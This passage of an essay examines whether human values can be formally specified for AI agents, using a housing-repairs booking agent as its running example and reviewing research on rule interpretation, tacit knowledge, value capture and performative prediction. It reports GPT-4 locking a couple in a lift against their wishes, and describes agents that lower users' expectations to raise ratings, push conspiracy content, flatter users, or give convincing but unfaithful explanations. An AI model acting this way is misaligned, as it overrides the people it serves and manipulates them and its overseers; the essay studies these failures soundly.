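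He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a reading in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They told GPT-4 that it was controlling a lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their safety. When later told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

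To measure such differences, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules of the form "Your response must...". They then asked five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether each chatbot response in a set of real user conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model gave a different answer from the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations for two rules, one requiring the response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requiring it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

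These figures sound worse than they are, because one dissenting model is enough to break a consensus. Suppose each of the five models independently departs from the usual verdict on a conversation 13 per cent of the time. All five will agree in only about half of the conversations, since 0.87^5 is roughly 0.50. But for them to disagree in 85 per cent of conversations, each model would have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question.

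Some of the disagreement probably comes from applying rules where they have little relevance. For example, asked whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, a strict reader might say no because the recipe never mentions humanity, while a generous reader might say yes because soup does people good. He et al. note that constitutional AI includes no explicit check of whether a rule applies to a situation. Adding one might remove much of the disagreement, which would make that part of the limit temporary.

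The researchers also tried instructions modelled on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. They wrote twelve, including one for reading a rule narrowly by its text and another for reading it broadly by its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest without any such instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on others. The instructions reduced the uncertainty without eliminating it, which is roughly what Hart would have predicted.

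Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. For this experiment, He and colleagues gave one model the twelve instructions in turn to stand in for twelve readers. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, which is 1 bit when the readings split evenly. Another model then revised five of the rules to lower the entropy. The average for "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 bits to 0.033 when the rule instead required the response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". For the rule on privacy and property, it fell from 0.345 to 0.096. These results held on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

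A revision can increase agreement by changing what a rule requires. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version only forbids promoting or condoning them. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule but satisfied the old one only on a generous reading. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but this revision removed the requirement to oppose torture and slavery.

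He and his colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still not match what the rule's makers intended. They did not ask people to judge the same conversations, so we can't tell whether people would have agreed more than the models did. Newer models might also behave differently. The repairs company could probably get any five models to agree about notices by replacing "reasonable notice" with "24 hours' notice", but that would not help the night worker.

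## Can a meaning be formalised while a society is still settling it?

Suppose the repairs agent starts announcing visits in a block's group chat. Some tenants read the chat every hour and others muted it months ago, and nobody has yet settled whether a message there counts as notice. In a year or two the tenants will probably agree, after complaining to each other, copying each other and occasionally turning a plumber away. Until then no manager or tenant has the answer, however good their judgement, so the agent cannot learn it from any one of them.

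### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people may be keeping it secret or may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Collins met many examples in the 1970s among scientists copying a new kind of laser. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes one. The wire from a heavy capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. Scientists working from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and their lasers failed. Those who knew a group with a working laser copied its frame, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, so their lasers had a chance of working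 even if they didn't know why. Once people understood that the wire had to be short, anyone could write it down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. Cyclists, for example, can't say how they balance. In Polanyi's formula, a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed and inversely proportional to the angle of tilt. Nobody can ride by calculating that radius, but a robot with fast enough reactions might.

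*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group does. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it could not judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the community of martial artists decides what counts as right.

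The repairs company relies on all three. Everyone in the office knows the doorbell at flat 12 is broken, but nobody has told the agent. A plumber can feel when a joint is tight. The tenants are still working out whether the group chat counts.

Collins holds that people can in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not the third, "as far as we can foresee". He says we won't get there by small steps from what we know now. He also says that the book contains no prophecy, since some genius may explain social life scientifically tomorrow. His position is therefore between "not yet" and "never". If the limit were merely temporary, we would have no reason to expect more of the same effort to fail. Collins gives such a reason, but he does not claim that nothing could ever succeed. A company planning next year's software can treat the limit as permanent, though a philosopher asking what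 machines could ever do cannot.

Collins also notes that the three kinds feel the same to the person who lacks them, because she has to learn each by spending time with people who know. The kinds also usually come mixed together. So when people fail to put something into writing, they can't tell from the failure which kind it is. For example, the agent may keep sending plumbers who can't get into flat 12 only because it lacks a note about the doorbell, while its engineers suspect that it lacks some subtle understanding of tenants.

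In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) objects to how broadly Collins uses "explicit". On Collins's account, people can make knowledge explicit by spelling it out, by explaining the task scientifically, or by building a machine that performs it. A robot that balances a bicycle would therefore make a cyclist's knowledge less tacit, even if she had never heard of the robot and still couldn't say how she balances. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and thinks Collins has confused a person's knowledge of a task with the task itself.

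This seems right, and it changes what the verdicts imply for formalisation. When Collins says that people can make somatic knowledge explicit, he would accept a machine that demonstrably has the skill, such as riding a bicycle, and does not require a cyclist to define it. By the same standard, a machine that handled social conventions as well as a local does would seem to make collective knowledge explicit, even if nobody could write down any of the conventions.

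That possibility looks less remote than it did in 2010. Programmers used to interview experts and turn their answers into rules, and Collins argued that such rules described a society only from outside. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation, because they learn from language as people use it and can keep up as it changes. He still denies that learning from the internet is the same as growing up in a society. Small children begin to learn right and wrong from their families, whereas developers correct a language model after it has learned from text. He allows that machines that can understand speech and recognise objects might one day have the equivalent of a childhood.

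### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne use an earlier survey to show how much of a group's knowledge is never published. Collins had sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called the work professionally done, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. They did so because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper was a stale kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which do not include language models.

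Several of these reasons seem fairly easy to find in writing. A model could look up the author's record or notice that a journal's contributors keep citing one another. Collins and Thorne grant that someone could build an index of self-citation, but doubt that anyone could say where to draw the line. They also worry that a judge relying on what physicists usually write would reject every radical idea. The physicists knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein, and they sometimes give a respected colleague's wild idea a hearing. The worry is reasonable, but only physicists took part in the survey, so it can't show how often a model would decide differently.

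The argument is stronger for knowledge that is too new for anyone to have written down. According to Collins and Thorne, new ideas start in conversation and reach print as people come to agree on them. People can eventually write down each piece of relational knowledge, but new pieces keep appearing. An agent trained on the company's records may therefore always be out of date about something, though seldom about the same thing for long.

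### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses the Monty Hall puzzle. One of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens box C to show a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because A still has a one-in-three chance of containing the car, which leaves a two-in-three chance for B.

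In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. A year or so later, language models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had added a correction by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

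In April 2025 they tried their own version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. The answers from all 20 models recommended switching to B, and none took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did consider this, and some mentioned milk and meat. A survivor who wants a goat does better to keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one, or to ask for box C, where the goat is already in view.

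The comparison between the people and the models is less fair than it looks. Fourteen people replied, and the researchers discarded two who gave no explanation and two who got stuck disputing the standard solution. Even if all four counted as failures, ten out of 14 people would have succeeded, against none out of 20 for the models. A more serious problem is that the researchers first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, but gave the models only the new question. Someone who has just heard the answer will wonder why anyone is asking again, and the apocalypse is the obvious change. "Switch" is also a correct answer if the survivors still want the car.

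The result fits the explanation that models improve when the written record does. It also fits the rival explanation that models have become better at reasoning, though not good enough to spot this twist. Another of Collins's variants supports the second explanation. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Few people are likely to have written about that version, and Collins and Thorne admit that ChatGPT's success remains a puzzle.

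Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two if people discuss their paper. Both explanations predict that, so a success would not favour either one. A better test would be to write many new twists, publish half, and give them all to older and newer models. If only the record matters, the newer models should do better than the older ones only on the published half. Collins and Thorne have also started a test in which the record may change while the facts stay the same. They asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism and got the answer no. They plan to keep asking, in case politically driven research changes the literature and the answers with it.

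Their own position has a weak and a strong form. In places they claim only that some improvements come mainly from the written record, and accept that better design and training can improve models too, which is plausible. Elsewhere they say that models seem cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer" and fail as soon as a question is new. This is hard to reconcile with recent proofs by OpenAI's models that solved previously unsolved problems. But Collins and Thorne expect machines to do well in what they call *hypernormal* science, where researchers agree so fully about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Proving theorems in Lean fits that description, so they could reply that such successes are consistent with their view.

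Better reasoning might well lead an agent to wonder whether survivors want goats, since the reasons to wonder already exist. But an agent can't work out by reasoning whether tenants will come to accept a group chat as notice if they haven't made up their minds.

### Words that people go on contesting

Some words stay unsettled for much longer. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, begins with an easy dispute, in which one person says a picture is painted in oils and another says it is tempera. They agree about what it means to paint in oils, so an expert could settle the matter by examining the paint. People who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may not agree about what makes something a work of art.

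Gallie thought that using some concepts properly involves arguing endlessly about how to use them. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can weigh differently. What counts as achieving it may change unpredictably, and each side knows that others dispute its use. Gallie compared this to a championship without a fixed scoring system. The title belongs to the team that plays best, but the teams play in different styles, and each team's supporters have their own idea of what playing best means.

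He added two conditions to separate these disputes from mere confusion. Both sides must look back to the same example, which they admire, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to keep up its standard. Otherwise, they may just be using one word for two things, as if one person meant a river bank and the other a savings bank. The quarrel over six visits in a month probably does not meet these conditions. The landlord and the tenants may have no shared example of a respectful visit, and their interests may simply conflict.

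Calling a concept "essentially" contested is also a strong claim, because whether the dispute continues depends on what people do in the future. Parts of a contested concept can settle while people still dispute the rest. In 1900 many people would have called a country democratic even if women could not vote there, and few would now.

A dispute over a word's meaning also doesn't prevent anyone from formalising one side's view. Mathematicians have defined several rival versions of "fair" exactly. They cannot supply a version that every side accepts as the meaning of the word, and a developer who picks one of the existing definitions is taking a side.

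### Two options and a small improvement

A single person can also face such a conflict. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that real values, such as liberty and equality, can clash, and that there may be no common measure for deciding between them. He thought that something of real worth would be lost whichever value gave way, but he did not think that values were just a matter of taste or that people could never find a sensible compromise. Spizzirri's second reason for distrusting specifications is a version of this view.

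People make these trade-offs every day, and a sceptic can answer that someone who takes a better-paid job further from home seems to have put a price on her evenings. The *small-improvement argument*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has done much to develop, gives a reason to doubt that such a price always exists.

Suppose a tenant needs a new bathroom. Under plan A, the plumbers do everything in one exhausting day. Under plan B, they make four short visits over a month. She thinks it over and finds neither plan better than the other, so perhaps they are equally good. Now the company offers plan A+, which is plan A finished half an hour sooner. She clearly prefers A+ to A. If A and B were exactly equal, she should also prefer A+ to B:

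if A+ is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A+ is better than B

But she still doesn't find A+ better than B. So A and B were not equal after all, and neither was better.

Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers say that such options can't be compared. Chang's reply starts from the fact that Mozart was more creative than a hopeless painter. Chang then imagines a line of painters from the hopeless one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Such a small improvement doesn't seem enough to make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But the same reasoning would prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand, so Chang's opponents can reasonably resist it.

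The tenant's reaction has more ordinary explanations. One plan may be better for her, and she may not know which. That would be a temporary limit, since she might find out by living through both kinds of repair. Or "better for her" may be vague, as the philosopher John Broome has suggested about cases like this, so that no definite fact settles whether A+ is better than B. Unless her refusal to rank the plans reflects more than doubt, the argument does not show that they are unranked.

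The company could look for signs of parity in its data. Suppose tenants split evenly between A and B, while 95 per cent choose A+ over A. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A and B equal scores and puts A+ about 2.94 ahead of both, so it predicts that 95 per cent will choose A+ over B. If only about half do, no single set of scores fits all three results. This mismatch would not prove parity, because people find it easier to compare two nearly identical plans than two very different ones.

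### Formalising an incomplete ranking

A model that gives each option a single number has to treat any two options as better, worse or equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that this leaves out *preferential gaps*, where a person neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps, but they also point to several ways to represent gaps formally, such as giving each option more than one score.

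The tenant's plans show how this works. Plan C is a new offer that needs only one fairly short visit.

| Plan | Score for days left undisturbed | Score for short visits |
|---|---|---|
| A: one long day | 9 | 2 |
| A+: the same, half an hour shorter | 9 | 2.5 |
| B: four short visits | 4 | 8 |
| C: one fairly short visit | 9 | 7 |

Suppose one plan counts as better only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Then A+ beats A, and the rule ranks neither against B, which matches the tenant's judgements. But the rule is too strict, because it also leaves C and B unranked. Plan C is one point worse than B for short visits and five points better for undisturbed days, and almost anyone would choose it over B.

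The company can fix this by asking her roughly how much each score matters. Suppose she says undisturbed days deserve between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. One plan is then better than another if its weighted total is higher at every weighting in that range. As the weight on undisturbed days rises, B's total falls from 6.8 to 5.2 and C's rises from 7.6 to 8.4, so C is the best plan throughout. A's total rises from 4.1 to 6.9 and A+'s from 4.45 to 7.05. Both are below B at 30 per cent and above it at 70 per cent, while A+ is always above A.

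If the small-improvement argument works, it sets a principled limit on specifications that use a single number, but not on those that use several. The richer ranking still doesn't determine whether the agent should book A+ or B, so the agent might ask the tenant to choose.

Few alignment researchers seem to have tried rankings of this sort. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79 per cent never said what they meant by values, while 90 per cent treated values as measurable. They also found that 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, which normally assumes that every pair of options can be ranked. They classed 53 per cent as treating values as fixed, but that figure is unreliable because their readers agreed on the question only about half the time. If the field has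 mostly used single scores, the failures of those scores are only weak evidence against the alternatives.

### Agreeing on a procedure

One tenant can set her own range of weights, but the tenants in a block and their landlord will set different ones. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people who build AI systems should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. His reason is that even if they found the true theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone else. He suggests three ways to look for fair principles.

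They could start from what people already agree on for different reasons, such as basic human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls. Or they could combine people's actual views, for example by discussion and voting. A tenant who didn't know whether she worked nights would probably want the agent to ask about working hours before it booked a visit. Everyone in the block might accept that rule and still disagree about whether six visits in a month are respectful.

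Each method has weaknesses, many of which Gabriel raises himself. Codes of AI ethics from around the world tend to endorse the same words, such as "fairness", but give them different meanings, which is the problem Gallie described. Rawls's thought experiment produces only what somebody imagines people would choose, and Arrow's theorem limits what voting can do. People can also disagree about whether a procedure is fair. Tenants, for example, might disagree about whether each of them should have one vote or those who get the most visits should have more say. Still, people often accept the result of an election they lost, so it may be easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome.

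In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that no single decision will be enough. A system can have a well-specified objective and be open to inspection, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. For example, a repairs agent might do exactly what the housing staff like while the tenants feel hounded. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as ongoing governance, in which the people affected can contest decisions and get them changed.

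If the tenants vote that a message in the group chat counts as notice, the agent gets an exact rule. The vote sets a meaning for "notice" rather than discovering what it meant all along, and the tenants who lost may still think the rule is bad. If the tenants can vote again next year, the specification is not closed, so Spizzirri's argument does not rule it out. An agent that has been posting in the chat for six months will already have influenced what the tenants consider normal. The company should also announce the vote outside the chat, or people who muted it will miss the announcement.

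## What happens to a concept when an AI system formalises it and acts on it?

Before the company used an agent, its plumbers gave tenants about 12 hours' notice. When the office asked tenants how much notice would be reasonable, their answers averaged 24 hours, so the company told the agent to give 24. A year later, tenants had got used to a full day's warning and arranged childcare and shifts around it. When the office asked again, the average answer was 30 hours. The specification matched what tenants meant by reasonable notice on the first day, but their meaning changed because the agent followed it.

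### How people respond to being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied a similar process in psychiatry and the social sciences. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, he describes people as "moving targets" for the experts who classify them. People change in response to the classification, so the experts have to change the classification. Hacking calls this the *looping effect*.

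His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the higher numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities. Experts also settled on early sexual abuse that patients had forgotten as the cause, and patients then produced memories of it. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition and stopped expecting patients to have separate personalities, and patients stopped having them.

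Enthusiasts and sceptics still dispute whether anyone really had multiple personalities. Hacking thinks both sides can accept that nobody in 1955 lived and saw themselves as a "multiple", but that some people did by 1985. He contrasts this with high-functioning autism. People with those traits certainly existed before the name did, but the name gave them a new way to understand themselves and deal with others. So a looping effect doesn't show that experts invented the condition. If a condition has a stable biological cause, that cause may stay the same however patients react to the name.

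The effect can also be benign. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) mentions craftsmen of the Persian Empire who brought the king finer work every year, which changed what people could truthfully say about the craftsmen's nations.

Suppose the repairs agent treats mould as more urgent when a tenant reports breathing trouble. Tenants learn this from each other, and twice as many messages mention a cough. Some tenants are exaggerating, while others had real symptoms they hadn't thought worth mentioning. In either case, a reported cough no longer predicts what it did in the training data. The company can correct for this if someone still checks independently who is ill. The correction will be harder if managers start to call a tenant "vulnerable" because the agent flagged her. Hacking sees something similar in schools, where the criteria officials use to pick out autistic children come to define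 what counts as autism.

### When a measure replaces the aim

The managers' own standards can change too. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one such change in *Value Capture* (2024). People with rich or still-forming values enter a setting that offers a simpler, explicit version of those values. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen calls this *value capture*.

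Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, applicants had to find out what each school's mission was. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby, so choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school. Schools with unusual missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave up those missions.

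A dean who still believes in community work but chases the rankings to keep the school open is responding to an incentive, so Nguyen does not count that as a clear case of capture. The students are his clear case, although some cared about rankings only because employers did. His example of the United Nations' Human Development Index partly avoids this problem, because the committee behind it attached no concrete reward to a high place and published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and worked hard to rise in the ranking, though prestige may have been a sufficient incentive.

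People can be captured without changing how they describe their values. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, an academic still says she cares about truth and understanding but judges each of her articles by its citations. Similarly, the managers may still say they want to give reasonable notice but check only whether the dashboard shows 24 hours.

This makes a model's agreement with its human labellers unreliable evidence that it has learned a concept. If those managers label the next batch of training examples, the new reward model will probably agree with them more closely than the old one did. An engineer could conclude that the model has learned what reasonable notice means, when the managers have adopted the model's measure.

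Nguyen accepts some uses of simple measures. Someone can count her steps for a few months, then ask herself whether she feels healthier and stop counting if she doesn't. The company could likewise ask tenants now and then to say in their own words whether the notices let them plan their day, and change the measure if they say no.

### When does retraining settle down?

When a specification goes out of date, the obvious remedy is to retrain the agent. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out mathematically when retraining succeeds. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

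Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model is in use. Developers choose settings that minimise the *loss*, a penalty for errors. A model θ* is at a *stable point* if no other settings would have a lower loss on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

If developers retrain a model at a stable point, they get the same model back.

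For the repairs agent, θ can be the notice period in hours. Suppose that the average notice tenants call reasonable is

18 + 0.5 × (the notice they have been getting)

This fits the figures above, since tenants given 12 hours' notice ask on average for 24, and those given 24 ask for 30. Each year the company asks the tenants again and sets the notice period to their average answer, which minimises the average squared error. The notice goes from 24 hours to 30, 33, 34.5 and 35.25, approaching 36. That is the stable point, because tenants who get 36 hours ask on average for 18 + 18 = 36. A company that began with 72 hours would come down towards 36 too.

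Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the least that the loss curves upwards as the model changes, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best settings. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.5 because each extra hour of notice leads tenants to want another half hour.

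If each extra hour of notice made tenants want another 1.2 hours, retraining would not settle. Suppose tenants ask for 9.6 hours plus 1.2 times what they get. They again ask for 24 hours when they get 12, but further retraining then raises the notice to 38.4, 55.7 and 76.4 hours, and it keeps growing. Real tenants would presumably stop asking for more at some point, but by then the company would be giving much more notice than it did at the start.

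Sometimes there is no stable point. Suppose the company predicts what share of tenants will miss their visits, and sends everyone a reminder if the prediction is at least a half. Suppose also that tenants miss their visits only if they get no reminder. If the model predicts 0, the company sends no reminders, everyone misses their visit, and the retrained model predicts 1. The company then sends reminders, nobody misses a visit, and the next model predicts 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever, as it does in an example by Perdomo and colleagues with the same mathematical structure.

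*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails. Large neural networks do not generally satisfy the condition on γ. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but tenants who have had 24 hours' notice for a week may answer differently from those who have had it for years.

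Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. The benefit is clearest when each round overshoots and the next swings back. Pooling the last two rounds would slow the growth in the 1.2-hour example but would not stop it.

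A stable model may not be the most accurate one, since another model might lead people to behave more predictably. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart these two models can be, but the limit becomes weaker as sensitivity grows, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is worse by an arbitrarily large margin. An accurate model can also serve people badly. If tenants have learned from years of short notice not to hope for more, a model that predicts their low expectations can be both stable and accurate.

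### Which version of a person should count?

An agent that can change what tenants expect may have a reason to do so. Suppose the company trains it on tenants' satisfaction ratings. The agent might learn to announce that a plumber will come "some time in the next fortnight" and later narrow this to an afternoon, because tenants who expected a long wait give higher ratings. The ratings would be sincere, but the agent would have lowered the standard tenants used to give them.

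Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such cases by letting a person's reward function, the measure of how much they want each outcome, change over time and in response to the system. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him produces a positive total after three exposures. Bob would originally have wanted the system never to show him the theories, but once he believes them he wants it to continue.

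Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Judgements that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
| The person's view at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
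| The views they would have had without the system | It cannot aim to help people improve on those views, and may still influence them |
| The view at each moment, if the system leaves the development of their views unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The view at each moment, with no planning ahead | The system is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One specially chosen set of views | Somebody has to choose it |
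| Every view the person could come to hold must find the system at least as good as its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that relies on the person's first view, which looks like the safest way to avoid manipulation, can also fail someone whose views change. Derek wants above all to be a poet, so the system encourages him. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the system goes on encouraging him because it still follows his first view. Retraining the system on his new views would help Derek, but it would not help Bob, who would just tell the developers that he wants more conspiracy theories.

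More data would not settle these cases. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every view a person might come to hold and how its actions would change those views, and they still find a flaw in each rule. They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story told about them. A tenant who learns to trust the agent with her spare key might have the same scores as Bob, so the scores can't show whether the influence was legitimate.

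Their examples are deliberately simple and show only that each rule fails somewhere. A rule that fails for Bob might work well for booking plumbers. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a friend should count.

Their paper mentions two documented kinds of influence, clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users. Großmann expects broader effects, which he calls *performative target shift*. He suggests widespread AI use may gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, but he offers no measurements.

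### Spizzirri's specification trap

Spizzirri argues that such changes make every fixed specification unreliable for highly autonomous systems. His *specification trap* combines three problems: behaviour does not determine what ought to happen, some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and a system's operation creates situations its specification does not fit.

He thinks each problem undermines the usual remedies for the others. The company could collect more records to learn what tenants want, but those records would also contain the tenants' conflicts. It could avoid weighing those conflicts by keeping separate scores for undisturbed days and short visits. But if drones start inspecting leaks through open windows, the company may no longer know what counts as a visit, and the scores will lose their meaning. New records would not help if the staff still filled them in using the old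 categories.

On his account, a concept can *fork*, or split into two, and he considers this worse than an ordinary change in the data. Suppose developers try to make a system transparent by training it to give clear explanations, and it becomes able to give clear, convincing ones that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparency" could now mean clarity or faithfulness, and the training did not distinguish them. Similarly, an assistant may learn to build rapport with its users because trusting users are easier to assist. If they then explicitly approve actions they would have refused without that rapport, "consent" could mean explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation.

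Spizzirri says that these distinctions did not exist when the developers wrote the specification, but both are much older than AI, so the developers could have included them from the start. People have long known that a fluent excuse can be false, and courts have long set aside gifts to trusted advisers who used undue influence. The tenants' group chat is a better example of his point, because nobody had yet decided whether a message there counted as notice.

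The trap applies only to closed specifications, and Spizzirri distinguishes four ways in which a system can be closed:

- In *parameter closure*, its weights no longer change.
- In *objective closure*, the target it is trained towards no longer changes in response to its operation.
- In *oversight closure*, people stop correcting it or do so only as a formality.
- In *conceptual closure*, it cannot revise the categories it uses to interpret values.

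A system counts as closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed, even if its weights keep changing.

### Would frequent updates be enough?

Spizzirri replies that regular retraining only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. That is true, but a fixed target does little harm if it stays close to what people want. If each extra hour of notice makes tenants want another half hour, successive updates shrink the gap between what they get and what they ask for from six hours to three and then to one and a half. Spizzirri accepts that frequent retraining can keep the gap tolerable in current systems. He expects it to fail for the most capable ones because their ability to exploit the gap will grow faster than developers can close it, but his argument does not establish this forecast.

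Frequent updates help less when the system has influenced the people who supply the new data. Daily retraining on Bob's current wishes would adapt the system to his conspiracy theories sooner than yearly retraining would. Audit samples can reveal that the agent has drifted away from the managers, but they miss any drift the two share. Updates also can't correct a problem that nobody records. If the company measures only hours of notice, even hourly retraining will not reveal that the agent cancels most of its visits.

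Spizzirri proposes *constitutive* coupling rather than faster updates. A constitutively coupled system's values would consist in its continuing interaction with people, not in a record of their values that it revises from time to time. He lists four requirements: continuing contact with people who make moral judgements, feedback from real consequences, a part in moral discussion that remains open to revision, and the ability to change its own conceptual framework as well as its conclusions.

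Developers could check some of this by reading the training code to see whether the objective changes, and by finding out whether the system gets feedback from real repairs. It is much harder to tell whether the system's interactions *constitute* its values or merely supply data about them. Suppose two repairs agents hear the same complaints, revise their categories on the same days and make the same bookings. Spizzirri needs some further difference between them, but he admits he has no criteria for telling genuine responsiveness to reasons from a sophisticated imitation. He hopes researchers will eventually find the difference inside the network, but accepts that their current methods are not good enough for the most advanced models.

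He also requires an open system to revise its values in response to people while resisting manipulation. To do both, it would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and none of the rules that Carroll and colleagues compared could do that in general. Opening the specification therefore doesn't remove the problem and may even add to it, because people and the system can now influence each other. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open system's values might diverge from human values in ways that are hard to detect. He thinks people could manage this risk by watching the system develop, as psychologists do with children, but nobody has yet watched one, so they would lack the experience psychologists have gained from many children.

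His wording also leaves it unclear how much of the arrangement has to be open. At one point he says a specification that stays responsive to what it governs "is governance", which seems to cover tenants who vote on the rules every year. By his stricter definition, an agent that follows each year's rules until the next vote is still closed. People know how to build and check a system that meets the broader standard, and that standard is probably enough for an agent that books plumbers.

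### Is a moving target a third kind of limit?

A specification that becomes wrong because it is used doesn't seem to fit either kind of limit. More data would correct the current mismatch, which suggests that the limit is temporary, but using the corrected specification may create another mismatch, so the limit also looks like one of principle.

Some moving targets are clearly temporary limits. A company that knew how tenants respond to longer notice could set 36 hours on the first day and never change it. The specification would be closed and still be right, because the company had allowed for its effects. Learning how people respond may take years, but it requires only ordinary data collection.

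The problem with reminders is a limit in principle only for a model that must give a single number. The company can instead ask for two predictions, one for what happens with a reminder and one for without. The answers are 0 and 1, and both stay correct whatever the company decides.

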